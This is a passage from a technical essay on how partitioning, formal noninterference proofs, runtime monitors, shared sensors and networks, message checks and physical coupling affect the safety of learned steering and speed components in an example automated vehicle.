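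His trust in the receiver therefore does not carry over to learned components, but his other two objections still apply because they concern the test rather than the receiver. Noninterference cannot replace that trust, because it does not restrict how a permitted message affects the component that reads it. It can still establish that the list of permitted channels is complete, which matters more when the receiver cannot reliably reject harmful messages.

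Designers can then work on the channels that remain. They can have the kernel clear shared memory before a learned component runs, which removes the scratch-memory problem with little overhead. They can also keep messages small enough to test every possible value. Engineers can run every test of the speed component twice, once with the turning flag set and once with it clear. They couldn't test every value of a planned path of 20 points, each with two 16-bit coordinates, because there are more than 10¹⁹² of them. Even the flag needs care, because training may never have included a set flag on a straight road. This is a good reason to put a conventional checker in the channel, which would give a practical use to the third component that Rushby considered artificial.

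### Di Vito's avionics model

Di Vito's 1998 report for NASA, *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, formalized the comparison with separate computers. He considered strict noninterference too strong for avionics, because partitions have to communicate, and worried that a version with exemptions might exempt too much.

Let C be the list of commands that the shared computer executes, D(C) the list of results they produce, and P(·, a) an operation that keeps only the entries belonging to application a. The computer is well partitioned if, for every a,

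P(D(C), a) = D(P(C, a)).

The left side is what a computed on the shared machine. The right side is what it would have computed alone.

Di Vito illustrates the test with two applications that each read a sensor, add 1 and send the result to an actuator. By mistake, both store the result at memory location 1001. The first application reads 7 and stores 8, and the second reads 12 and stores 13. If the first finishes before the second starts, the actuators get the correct values, 8 and 13. If the kernel suspends the first application just before it sends its result, the second overwrites the 8, and both actuators get 13. On a separate computer, the first application would have sent 8, so the system fails the test. An engineer who only ran the applications one after the other would have missed the error.

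Di Vito used PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that three designs pass whenever every command stays within its access rights. In the simplest design, partitions share nothing. The second lets them take turns using the processor's registers, which the kernel saves and restores. The third adds communication through kernel services. For this design, he gives the imaginary separate computers a common communication state so that each message arrives as it does on the shared machine.

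The turning flag would fail the test for the simplest design, because the speed component brakes differently when it runs alone. It would pass the test for the design with communication, because separate computers connected by a line would behave the same way. That is the right result for partitioning, but it doesn't show that the flag is true, since a false flag would also pass.

The proofs are about models of a kernel, not kernel code, and they leave out timing. They assume hardware that keeps applications in separate domains and lets the kernel control every access. They also treat each instruction as a single step that reads and writes a known list of locations. The proofs do not cover an accelerator that writes to memory on its own unless engineers model its writes as some partition's commands.

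### seL4's information-flow proof

The seL4 kernel hands out access rights as capabilities. *seL4: from general purpose to a proof of information flow enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) gives a computer-checked proof that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C enforce a form of intransitive noninterference, and describes it as the first such proof for a general-purpose kernel. Murray and colleagues had to modify seL4 to make the theorem true, and it holds only for systems configured as they specify, with isolated partitions and controlled channels between them.

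In the example vehicle, such a proof would rule out accidents like the one with the file names. If the configuration gave the steering component no channel to the speed component, no system call by the steering component could change the kernel data visible to the speed component.

Murray and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's and linker's output on supported processors if developers build the kernel with the right settings, so the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct in those cases. The hardware assumption remains. The proof covers only the channels in its model of the processor. The seL4 Foundation says that this model omits some channels and that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute".

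The theorem also applies only to single-core systems, according to slides from NICTA (2013), an Australian research organisation. An engineer who ran the steering and speed components at the same time on different cores could not rely on it.

### Two violations in the ARINC 653 standard

In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) modelled how partitions on multiple cores exchange messages under the 2019 edition of ARINC 653, the avionics standard whose ports the example vehicle uses. They tried to prove intransitive noninterference, but the proof failed in two places, both because of problems that researchers had already found in the single-core standard.

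A receiving partition can influence the sender through a full queue, even though the channel is meant to carry data only the other way. Under the standard, a partition that sends a message to a full queue gets an error, and whether the queue is full depends on how quickly the receiver empties it. If the steering component sends its planned path to the speed component and the speed component stops reading, the steering component starts to get errors that its programmers may not have planned for.

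The other is more serious for control authority. The standard's send and receive functions do not check that a port belongs to the partition using it, so a program can use another partition's port by guessing its identifier. In the example vehicle, the steering component could guess the identifier of the speed component's port to the brake manager and send a brake command. That would break the single-writer property, even though the access table does not give the steering component the right to send brake commands. An operating system may well add the check, but engineers who rely on ports to protect an actuator should confirm that theirs does.

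Sun and colleagues repaired the model by adding the ownership check and silently discarding messages that arrive at a full queue, then proved that the revised version satisfies noninterference. The ownership check has no obvious drawback, but discarding messages is awkward in a control system because the speed component would get no signal that a brake command had been lost. A buffer that keeps only the latest command would never have to discard a new one.

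The proof applies to a model that the researchers translated by hand from the standard's pseudocode and English text, not to any vendor's operating system. It covers start-up, scheduling, sending and receiving, and took four weeks. The researchers assume that each small step in the hardware happens on one core at a time and takes effect all at once. On many real processors, the same writes can become visible to different cores in different orders, and the model does not represent this.

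### Timing channels

All three proofs leave out time. A timing channel exists when one component's activity affects the timing of another component's events. Rushby's simplest example is a partition that gives up the processor early, so the next partition starts sooner and can detect the early start.

Noninterference as defined above compares outputs and their order but not their timing. In the earlier scheduling example, the camera network's accelerator made the speed component overrun its slot. If the speed component still produces the same commands in the same order, the test passes even though the commands reach the brakes too late. Benattar and colleagues give one system that passes the untimed test but fails when time is added to the model, and another that does the reverse.

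Security engineers often settle for making a timing channel too slow to be useful, typically below 10 bits per second, by adding random delays or making clocks less precise. Rushby points out that this is worse than useless for partitioning. Slowing the channel hinders a spy, who needs many observations to recover a message, but random delays also make the timing of every command less predictable, and a single late brake command can cause a crash.

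seL4's proofs rely on a scheduler that gives each partition a fixed slot in rotation, which removes Rushby's early-finish channel. They go no further, because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, the verification has no concept of time. A partition can still affect the next one's speed through what it leaves in shared hardware such as caches.

In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) argued that operating systems should prevent this routinely, just as they protect memory, and built a version of seL4 that tries to do so. It can give partitions separate copies of the kernel, and it runs its protective operations whenever the processor switches between copies. Ge tested the design on Arm and x86 processors. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* claims that a proof is possible for hardware that meets a stated contract. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) aims to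 extend seL4's existing proofs to cover time protection, keeping the fixed slots.

A finished proof would apply to the example vehicle only if its processor, including the accelerator, met the contract. Even then, it would show only that other components cannot change the speed component's timing. A speed component that always needs 25 ms would meet that condition and still miss its 20 ms slot in every cycle.

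## Influence through shared sensors, shared network layers and messages

Both learned components in the example vehicle depend on the camera network, and designers may also let the steering component send messages to the speed component. The access rules permit these paths, so memory protection and scheduling do not stop an error from travelling along them.

### One camera for two components

Suppose low sun washes out part of the camera's image. The camera network places a lane line half a metre too far to the left and misses a stationary van 60 m ahead, so the steering component steers left and the speed component holds the vehicle's speed. Both components have responded properly to the data they received and commanded only their own actuators.

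Neither component has sent the other anything. Partitioning allows both components to use the camera because reading an image does not change it for the other. The same two mistakes would have occurred if the components had run on separate computers connected to the same camera.

Safety analyses often exclude this kind of fault by assumption. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency-braking system whose learned component detects signs. The analysis assumes that the camera works, stays calibrated and captures the scene faithfully, and that images arrive uncorrupted and in the right order. These assumptions help engineers work out how much risk comes from the learned detector. They are less suitable for a vehicle where two components share a camera, because one camera fault can then affect both the steering and the brakes.

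### One feature extractor for two outputs

The camera network also contains shared parts. Most of its layers form a feature extractor, or backbone, which converts an image into a list of numbers called features. Two small output heads then convert the features into lane positions and obstacle distances. If x is the image, E the extractor with parameters θ, and φ the parameters of each head, the network computes

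lane positions = g_lane(E_θ(x), φ_lane),
distances = g_dist(E_θ(x), φ_dist).

Current driving models use the same arrangement on a larger scale. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes Xiaomi-Drive-o1, a model whose five tasks have separate output heads but all train the same backbone.

Sharing an extractor between tasks takes less computing time and hardware than running a separate network for each task, as *RMT-PPAD* (2025) points out. It can also improve accuracy, because each task benefits from what the extractor learned for the others.

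If the extractor produces nearly the same features for a white lorry as for bright sky, neither head can distinguish the two. The distance head may miss the lorry while the lane head extends the lane through it. The kernel cannot prevent this because the extractor and both heads belong to one program in one partition. Moving the heads into separate partitions would not help, since each would still need permission to read the features.

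### Training one output can change the other

Sharing layers also lets the components influence each other before the car is driven. Suppose the extractor computes a single feature, z = wx, where w is a trained weight and x is a number taken from the image. The lane head estimates the car's distance from the lane centre as 0.1z metres, and the distance head estimates the gap to an obstacle as 20z metres. With w = 1 and x = 2, the outputs are 0.2 m and 40 m.

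Engineers then find that the car was really 0.25 m from the lane centre. They retrain the network on lane data, which raises w to 1.25. The lane output is now correct, but the distance output has risen to 50 m, even though the obstacle is still 40 m away and nobody changed the distance head. Every distance the network reports is now 25 per cent too long. A speed component that brakes at 5 m/s² once the reported gap is 40 m will now start braking when the real gap is 32 m. From 20 m/s, the car would reach the obstacle at about 8.9 m/s unless something else intervened.

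Training could have corrected the lane output without changing the distances by raising the lane head's own weight from 0.1 to 0.125. But ordinary training adjusts whichever weights reduce the error, including shared ones.

For small updates, a standard approximation predicts whether training on lanes will help or harm the distances. Let L_lane and L_dist be the two outputs' average errors on the training data. A training step of size η changes the shared parameters to

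θ′ = θ − η∇L_lane(θ),

and the distance error becomes approximately

L_dist(θ′) ≈ L_dist(θ) − η ∇L_dist(θ)·∇L_lane(θ).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the distance error falls too, but if they point in opposite directions, the error rises. This is why *DriveFoundry* treats gradient alignment as important when training tasks together. But the approximation is of little use for large steps. In the one-feature example, the distance error was zero before the update, so its gradient was also zero, and all the harm came from the size of the step.

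Researchers call the harmful effect negative transfer. *UV-M3TL* (2026) attributes it to tasks that need different information from the same data, such as where objects are and what they mean. YOLOP is a network that detects vehicles, drivable road and lane lines. According to *RMT-PPAD*, its developers compared joint training with training for each task alone, and joint training worsened every measure except recall, the share of real vehicles that the network detected. This is evidence that the tasks compete for the shared layers. The comparison does not measure how much a later update to one task would change another task's outputs, which the example vehicle's engineers need to know.

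They have three main ways to control the problem:

| Method | What retraining the lane output can do to the distances | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the shared layers | Nothing | The lane head can use only the existing features |
| Use separate extractors | Nothing | A second extractor needs its own memory and computing time |
| Retrain the shared layers and retest | Anything, though tests may detect it | Both outputs need a full set of tests after every update |

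Freezing works because the formula for the distances contains θ and φ_dist but not φ_lane. If engineers change only φ_lane, the distances stay the same for every image. They must also freeze any running averages that the shared layers store to rescale their inputs, since training can update these even when the weights stay fixed. However, a new lane head cannot recover information that the extractor discards. If the extractor's features do not distinguish yellow roadworks lines from white ones, training the lane head alone will not enable it to separate them.

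Separate extractors remove this limit, but the example vehicle's schedule has no room for them. The camera network uses 40 ms of each 100 ms cycle. A second network of the same size would bring the total to 135 ms, so the car would need another accelerator, smaller networks or a slower cycle. *Cognitive-Causal Multi-Task Learning with Psychological State Conditioning for Assistive Driving Perception* (2026) describes a compromise in which each task keeps its own parameters but can use features from the others, though this still adds parameters. *UV-M3TL* combines a shared branch with task-specific ones. These designs reduce the conflict between tasks, but an update to the shared part can still change every output.

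Retesting preserves the benefits of shared training, but it provides only statistical evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the distance head fails on fewer than one image in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 representative, independent images without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. They need as many again for the lane head, and must repeat both tests whenever θ changes.

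Freezing the shared layers is probably the best choice for small corrections to one output, because the guarantee is exact and requires almost no extra work. If engineers have to change those layers, they should treat both components as new versions and retest them.

### How often both components fail

Freezing does not make the two outputs fail independently, since a fault in the frozen extractor still reaches both. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each component has a probability of 0.001 of failing on a given journey. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is

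0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

Now suppose that a tenth of each component's failures come from the shared extractor, and that an extractor failure always affects both. The extractor then fails with probability 0.0001, and each component fails for its own reasons with probability 0.0009. The probability that both fail is about

0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00010081.

This is about 0.0001, a hundred times the figure for independent failures. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail because of one shared source.

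Almost all of the joint risk comes from the extractor. If neither component ever failed for its own reasons, the probability of joint failure would fall only from 0.00010081 to 0.0001. Halving the extractor's failure rate would cut that probability roughly in half.

More generally, if each component fails with probability p and a share β of those failures is common to both, the joint probability is about

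βp + (1 − β)²p².

When the shared term dominates, this is roughly β/p times the independent estimate, so assuming independence becomes more misleading as components improve. If both components became ten times more reliable but a tenth of their failures still had a shared cause, the independent estimate would be too low by a factor of about a thousand.

Rushby describes aircraft certification as aiming to ensure that failures whose combination could be catastrophic are independent and individually improbable. A car that drifts out of its lane can still brake, and one that fails to brake may still be able to steer around an obstacle. If the steering and braking components fail together, neither can compensate for the other, so a safety case that multiplies their failure rates needs evidence that the failures are independent.

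### Testing the assumption of independence

Two components with completely separate networks share no weights, but if both read the same camera, their errors could still coincide because some images are hard for any network.

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured such overlaps in CARLA, a driving simulator. They drove a simulated car through one town, recorded 2,000 images from each of five forward-facing cameras, and ran several object detectors on them. In one test, two detectors of different design, YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, processed the same images. Both were right on 58.4 per cent of the images. At least one was right on 71.0 per cent, so both were wrong on the other 29.0 per cent.

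To compare this with independence, we need each detector's own error rate. YOLOv8n was wrong on 31.1 per cent of the images. At least one detector was wrong on 41.6 per cent, so RT-DETR's rate was

41.6 + 29.0 − 31.1 = 39.5 per cent.

If the errors had been independent, both detectors would have been wrong on 31.1 per cent of 39.5 per cent, or about 12 per cent of the images. The same calculation applies to a test in which YOLOv8n processed images from two cameras 30 cm apart:

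| Arrangement | Images on which both were wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two detectors, one camera | 29.0% | About 12% |
| One detector, two cameras 30 cm apart | 28.7% | About 10% |

RT-DETR was wrong about 93 per cent of the images that YOLOv8n got wrong, but only 15 per cent of the images that YOLOv8n got right.

These figures overstate the overlap because a single error made the whole image count as wrong, so the two detectors could both fail on an image of a crowded street while missing different cars. Nagao and Machida therefore also counted errors object by object. On that measure, the two detectors still shared errors on an average of 9.6 per cent of objects, compared with very roughly 3 per cent if their errors were independent.

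Detectors with different designs shared fewer errors. YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, which belong to the same family, shared errors on 15.6 per cent of objects, while FCOS and SSD, the best pair, shared them on 7.1 per cent. Adding more detectors had a limited effect. YOLOv8n alone was wrong on 31.1 per cent of the images, and five detectors of different designs were all wrong on 22.9 per cent.

The experiment used one simulated town, and all the detectors did the same task. Lane detection and distance estimation are different tasks, so their errors may coincide less often. Still, the result is strong enough that engineers should measure how often errors coincide in their own vehicle before they multiply failure rates.

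### What separate sensors leave through

If each component had its own camera, dirt on one lens or a broken cable would no longer affect both. But two cameras side by side are exposed to much the same glare and fog, and the test with cameras 30 cm apart suggests that moving a camera slightly does little to change which errors a detector makes.

Sensors that work on different physical principles should be less likely to fail together. A LiDAR measures distance with its own laser pulses, so low sun that blinds a camera may not affect it. Even so, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example of radar and LiDAR failing together. The algorithms that process their data sometimes have difficulty distinguishing stationary objects from the background, so both are more likely to miss the same one. Adding a different kind of sensor therefore removes only the failures specific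 to the old one. Bad weather, similar processing software or the same gap in the training data can still affect both.

Complete separation can also exclude useful information. A LiDAR may reliably detect a parked car but not establish whether the car is in the vehicle's own lane, and the best source of lane positions may be the learned camera network that the designers wanted to avoid.

### When a monitor may use learned outputs

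Designers normally do not let a runtime monitor use learned outputs, because its guarantee should not depend on software that nobody can verify. *Synergistic Simplex* builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design that follows this rule. The monitor in Perception Simplex detects obstacles with a LiDAR and a conventional geometric algorithm. An analysis guarantees that the algorithm will detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The monitor brakes when the learned detector has missed a dangerous obstacle, but it has no lane information, so it may also stop the car for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane.

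Synergistic Simplex also gives the monitor the learned lane positions. To determine when this is acceptable, the researchers draw the software as a graph. Each node is a function, such as lane detection or planning, and an arrow runs from one function to another that depends on it. A fault travels along each arrow with some probability. The graph has no loops, and all paths lead to the planner.

The researchers call a learned function independent of the obstacle detector, which the monitor supervises, if no chain of arrows connects the two in either direction. The lane detector is independent by this definition. If the lane positions are correct, the monitor still prevents every obstacle-detection fault from reaching the planner.

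If both learned functions are faulty, the new arrow adds some risk. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault reaches the planner directly, f₂ the probability that an obstacle-detection fault does so when no monitor stops it, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault reaches the monitor. The planner then fails with these probabilities:

| Design | Probability of failure when both functions are faulty | If f₁ = f₂ = f₃ = 0.5 |
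|---|---|---|
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.75 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.50 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.625 |

The researchers accept this increase because the original guarantee never covered lane faults.

The monitor must not use the output of an upstream function, meaning one that the obstacle detector depends on, such as image preprocessing. A fault in that function could corrupt both the detector and the monitor, which could not happen in Perception Simplex. If each fault passes along its arrow with probability 0.5, the planner's failure probability in this case rises from 0 to 0.25. The example vehicle's monitor should therefore not read features from the extractor that feeds the distance head.

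A downstream function, such as the planner, depends on the obstacle detector. Feeding a downstream function's output back to the monitor would create a loop. The analysis covers only one pass through the software and cannot handle loops, so the researchers exclude downstream functions and leave them for future work.

The guarantee also requires that obstacles be stationary or moving away and that the monitor operate within the limits for which engineers verified it. As with any monitor, the guarantee fails if the monitor's own measurements are corrupted.

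The definition of independence does not rule out faults caused by a shared network. Two output heads on one extractor count as independent because neither depends on the other, but a fault in the extractor can make both wrong at once. The theorem remains true, since it guarantees safety only when the lane output is correct, but the case it does not cover becomes much more common. With the failure rates used earlier, both outputs would fail on about one journey in 10,000 instead of one in a million.

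The researchers defend the assumption of correct lane positions by comparing it with the usual assumption that the brakes work. They argue that a car with wrong lane positions is already unsafe, whether or not the monitor uses them. This argument is fair but incomplete, because brakes do not normally fail as a result of an obstacle detector failing, whereas a lane head that shares the detector's extractor may well do so. A stricter rule would also forbid the monitor from using any output that shares an ancestor with the detector it supervises. In most cars this would rule out two heads on one backbone, and arguably two networks on one camera.

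The driving results show what designers gain by taking the risk. The researchers used an end-to-end driving model in CARLA and made it miss an obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. They ran each test ten times. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the model alone always crashed, and both monitors always stopped the car in time. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, nobody crashed, but the designs differed in how often the car finished its route:

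| Design | Routes finished | Average time when finished |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
| Perception Simplex | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

Lane positions let the monitor release the throttle for an obstacle in a neighbouring lane instead of making an emergency stop.

When a command proposed by the learned planner breaks a safety rule, the monitor can also send the planner that rule and request another command. The monitor accepts the new command only if it passes the same check, and otherwise applies its own safe command. Sending information from the monitor to the planner carries much less risk than the reverse because the monitor checks whatever command comes back. In a separate test in the nuPlan simulator, the car finished its route in 29 of 39 runs in which its planner had missed an obstacle in the car's lane.

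These experiments usefully demonstrate the benefit but are a poor test of the added risk. They took place in clear daylight with no other traffic. The researchers assumed throughout that the lane positions were correct, and they never tested a single fault that affects both outputs.

### Messages between the learned components

The example vehicle's designers might add a port between the steering and speed components so that the car slows before bends. The steering component would use it to send only the radius of the tightest bend in the next 50 m, not its whole planned path. If the speed component keeps sideways acceleration below 3 m/s², its speed limit for a bend of radius r metres is √(3r) m/s, or 6 m/s for a radius of 12 m.

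If a faulty steering component reports a bend with a 12 m radius on a straight road, the speed component brakes unnecessarily from 20 m/s to 6 m/s. The opposite error is worse: if the road does have a 12 m bend but the component reports a radius of 500 m, the car enters the bend at 20 m/s. Following it would take a sideways acceleration of 33 m/s², several times what ordinary tyres can provide. Partitioning does not block either message because the designers authorised the channel.

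A 16-bit radius has only 65,536 values, so engineers can test the speed component with every possible message in a given road situation, as they can with the turning flag.

Giving each port a fixed data type also helps. Rushby recommends naming ports after the data they carry, such as air-data samples, rather than after the receiving partition, so that programs don't build in assumptions about the system's layout. Engineers can then connect each name to a channel when they configure the system. The receiver can reject a steering angle that arrives where it expects a radius, but this type check doesn't catch a well-formed radius with a false value.

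Narrow messages can also leave out something the receiver needs. Braking from 20 m/s to 6 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 36.4 m, so the car can wait before braking if the bend starts 50 m ahead, but must brake almost at once if it starts 37 m ahead. A message that gives only the bend's radius is the same in both cases, so the speed component must either brake early every time or sometimes brake too late. More training cannot solve this, because the message omits the distance to the bend.

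Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, measure this loss by comparing the best possible decisions based on a restricted input with those based on everything known about the situation. The difference in average loss is the information gap, and only a change to the input can remove it. They tested controllers that decide whether a language model should help with a request, refuse it or ask for more information. For controllers that received only two on/off features of the model's internal state, the gap was between 0.0345 and 0.1166 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they also had the text of the policy they were meant to apply.

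The method could transfer to cars, although the numbers do not. Li and Shen also warn against checking situations only in pairs. Among three situations that produce the same message, every two can have a best decision in common even though no single decision is best for all three. Engineers should therefore check together all the road situations that produce a given message.

### Checking range and age

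A range check rejects impossible values, such as a radius of −12 m or one smaller than the car's turning circle, but not a 12 m radius reported on a straight road, because some real bends are that tight. The conventional checker described earlier could compare the message with the measured steering angle, but the speed component must receive the warning before the car starts to turn. An up-to-date map might provide an earlier check.

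A checksum, a short code computed from a message's contents, can reveal that the message changed on the way. Rushby points out that it cannot reveal that the sender addressed data to the wrong partition, because the sender makes that mistake before computing the checksum. A sender that computes the wrong radius will likewise attach a valid checksum to it. For wrong addresses, he suggests a trusted intermediary with its own list of authorised channels. Another option is to choose addresses at random from a very large range, so that a faulty sender is unlikely to produce one that is in use.

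Messages can also be correct but old. The usual protection is a time stamp, which lets the receiver reject data older than a set limit. That limit is hard to choose. In Rushby's example, a one-second-old altimeter reading is much less useful when an aircraft is landing than when it is cruising. The sender usually knows more than the receiver about how accurate a measurement is and how quickly it can change. Copying that knowledge into every receiver takes effort, and the copies may become inconsistent.

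### Kopetz's validity times

Rushby describes a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz in which the sender does this work. The sender attaches the time until which it guarantees a measurement's accuracy, instead of the time when it took the measurement. Suppose an engine's oil temperature can change by at most 1 per cent of its range per second, the sensor is exact, and the sender guarantees an accuracy of 0.5 per cent. The value is then valid for half a second after the measurement, and the receiver only has to check whether that time has passed.

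If the sensor itself has some error, the calculation becomes

validity period = (promised accuracy − sensor error) / fastest rate of change.

In the example vehicle, the gap to a stationary obstacle shrinks by 20 m every second. If the speed component needs the gap to within 2 m and the measurement may be wrong by up to 1 m, the value is valid for 50 ms. The camera network takes its image at the start of the cycle and the speed component starts 60 ms later, so the value has already expired, although a fixed age limit of 100 ms would have accepted it.

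For values that change this quickly, Kopetz proposed a second version in which the sender also supplies what the receiver needs to estimate the current value. If the message gives a gap of 50 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the speed component can calculate that the gap is 48.8 m after 60 ms. If the closing speed in the message is exact, the estimate drifts only when that speed changes. If it changes by at most 8 m/s every second, the drift takes at least half a second to reach 1 m, so the validity period grows from 50 ms to 500 ms.

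Even with all these checks, some faulty messages reach the speed component:

| Faulty message from the steering component | Check that rejects it |
|---|---|
| A steering angle sent through the radius port | Type |
| A radius of −12 m | Range |
| A correct radius from two seconds ago | Validity time |
| An old radius with a new validity time | None |
| A radius of 12 m on a straight road | None |

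A validity time is only as reliable as the sender's specified accuracy. Engineers can usually establish a maximum error for a wheel-speed sensor, but they have only test results, with no proven limit, for a distance that a neural network estimates from an image. They can set a validity time from measured errors, but an unusual image may produce a distance that is already wrong when it is sent.

Rejecting a steering component's messages does not end its influence, because the speed component must still choose a speed. If it assumes a straight road whenever a message is missing or invalid, the car may enter a bend too fast. If it assumes a tight bend, a steering component that sends only invalid messages can make the car brake hard. Designers could limit the harm in both cases by having the speed component use the last valid radius until it expires and then slow the car gently. A faulty steering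 component would still slow the car, but engineers could decide in advance how sharply.

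## Influence through the physical system under control

In an account by Lambregts that Rushby quotes, the autothrottle and the autopilot disturb each other through the motion of the aircraft. When the autopilot raises the nose to climb, the aircraft slows down. The autothrottle adds thrust to recover the speed, but the extra thrust makes the aircraft climb faster than the autopilot's target, so the autopilot lowers the nose. The aircraft then speeds up and the autothrottle cuts the thrust.

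Besides making the autothrottle respond weakly, engineers added compensation for turbulence and for changes in the aircraft's energy, and special handling of wind shear. Even so, according to Lambregts, the autopilot modes for reaching a selected altitude and for holding a vertical speed never worked satisfactorily. The Boeing 757 and 767 introduced another mode, Flight Level Change, whose logic relied on assumptions that hold only in some operations. In several incidents, it did not carry out the pilot's command properly.

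The example vehicle could have the same problem. Its designers could give the steering and speed components separate computers and cameras and remove every message between them, but both would still control the same car.

### Two stable loops that are unstable together

Let x₁ and x₂ be the errors of two control loops, such as a speed error and a flight-path error, and let a prime mark the value one control period later. Alone, each loop halves its error every period, so x₁′ = 0.5x₁ and x₂′ = 0.5x₂. Now suppose that each error also disturbs the other loop through the plant, with strength c:

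x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + cx₂
x₂′ = cx₁ + 0.5x₂.

Adding the equations shows that the sum of the errors is multiplied by 0.5 + c every period, and subtracting them shows that the difference is multiplied by 0.5 − c. These factors are the eigenvalues of the joint system, and the errors shrink to zero only if both lie between −1 and 1. With c = 0.6 they are 1.1 and −0.1, so the difference quickly shrinks towards zero, but the sum grows by 10 per cent a period and doubles about every seven periods.

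An engineer who tested either loop while holding the other's error at zero would find it stable. The instability requires influence in both directions. If x₁ disturbed x₂ but x₂ did not disturb x₁, both eigenvalues would be 0.5, however strong the disturbance.

For a learned controller, the engineer usually has no single number to put in place of 0.5 or c, because a network's response to a small error differs from one state to another and can change with retraining. A new speed component that passes all its own tests could therefore destabilise an unchanged steering component.

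### A brake monitor that ignores cornering

Coupling can also invalidate a safety proof without making anything unstable. A tyre has a limited amount of grip for braking and cornering together. In a common simplified model, the braking deceleration a_b and the sideways acceleration a_c must satisfy

a_b² + a_c² ≤ (μg)²,

where μ is the friction coefficient of the road and g is 9.8 m/s². With μ = 0.7, the tyres can give 6.86 m/s² in total.

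The example vehicle's brake monitor assumes that the fallback controller can always brake at 5 m/s², which stops the car from 20.3 m/s in about 41 m. Suppose the steering component swerves and uses 6 m/s² for cornering. The grip that remains for braking is

√(6.86² − 6²) ≈ 3.33 m/s²,

and the stopping distance becomes

20.3² / (2 × 3.33) ≈ 62 m.

The monitor still switches at a gap of 43.22 m, as its proof requires. If the obstacle lies on the car's curved path, the car hits it at about 11.7 m/s, although the brakes have received only commands from their owner and the declared fallback.

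| Sideways acceleration | Grip left for braking | Braking the fallback controller gets | Stopping distance from 20.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.86 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 41 m |
| 3 m/s² | 6.17 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 41 m |
| 5 m/s² | 4.70 m/s² | 4.70 m/s² | 44 m |
| 6 m/s² | 3.33 m/s² | 3.33 m/s² | 62 m |
| 6.5 m/s² | 2.19 m/s² | 2.19 m/s² | 94 m |

Ordinary bends cost nothing, so road tests would probably not reveal the problem.

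These figures are based on the simplifying assumption that cornering demand stays constant while the car slows. In a bend of fixed radius, sideways acceleration falls with the square of the speed, which leaves more grip for braking. The car would then stop in about 43 m, less than 2 m beyond the distance assumed in the monitor's design. The large error occurs only if the steering component keeps tightening the turn while the car slows, which a faulty one might do.

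### Assuming the worst of the other component

The monitor's designers could assume that the steering component's output is always the most harmful one possible. If they assume that steering may use 6 m/s² at any moment, the switching distance at 20 m/s rises from 43.22 m to about 64 m. On a straight road, the car would then brake about 20 m earlier than it needs to. If they assume that steering may use all 6.86 m/s², nothing remains for braking and no switching distance is safe.

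Control theorists have studied the same problem for systems that lose authority over some of their actuators. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) starts from an accident on the International Space Station. After the Nauka module docked, a software failure fired its thrusters, and the station lost control of its attitude for 45 minutes. Other thrusters counteracted them until Nauka ran out of fuel. Standard robust control works poorly in such cases because it requires disturbances to be much smaller than the controls.

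They write the system as

ẋ = Ax + Bu + Cw,

where u holds the commands that the controller still sets and w holds those of the lost actuators, which may take any value in their range. From all the effects that u can produce, they keep only those that remain available after u has cancelled the worst possible w. Call this set Z. If Z contains at least a small push in every direction, the controller can bring the system to rest from any starting state exactly when no eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. A more general condition covers sets Z that lack some directions.

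A cart has two motors that directly set its velocity, one adding up to 1 m/s in either direction and the other up to 0.6 m/s. With both under control, the cart can move at 1.6 m/s. If the weaker motor runs the wrong way at full speed, the cart can move at only 0.4 m/s and takes four times as long to reach its destination. If the stronger motor is out of control instead, the weaker one cannot fully cancel it, and the cart may never get there. *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2025) extends this line of work to nonlinear systems and measures the extra control energy instead of the extra time.

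The failure can also spread from one subsystem to healthy ones. Bouvier, Nandanoori and Ornik (2023) model a network, such as a power grid, in which each subsystem's state affects its neighbours' states (*Losing Control of your Network?*). They compare the strength of this coupling with the stability of each subsystem to calculate how large an unwanted input the rest of the network can withstand. In some networks, the healthy subsystems cannot return to rest, but a controller can keep them within bounds.

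Both analyses assume that the controller has live readings of what the lost actuators are doing, and the network version also assumes that every subsystem is informed of the failure. In the example vehicle, the speed component and the fallback controller would need to read the steering motor's actual position. This adds a permitted channel, though a sensor on the motor should be more trustworthy than a message from the steering component.

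How designers divide authority can determine whether a loss is survivable. *Graph-Based Controller Synthesis for Safety-Constrained, Resilient Systems* (Bucić, Ornik and Topcu, 2018) gives the example of a damaged vehicle on a grid that must stay within a three-by-three square. It can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. At each step an adversary chooses one of two groups of actions, and the controller must pick an action from that group. If one group is {north, east}, the adversary can choose it every time and force the vehicle out of the square within three steps. If the groups are {east, west} and {north, south, stay}, the controller can always undo its last move or stay put, so the vehicle remains safe forever.

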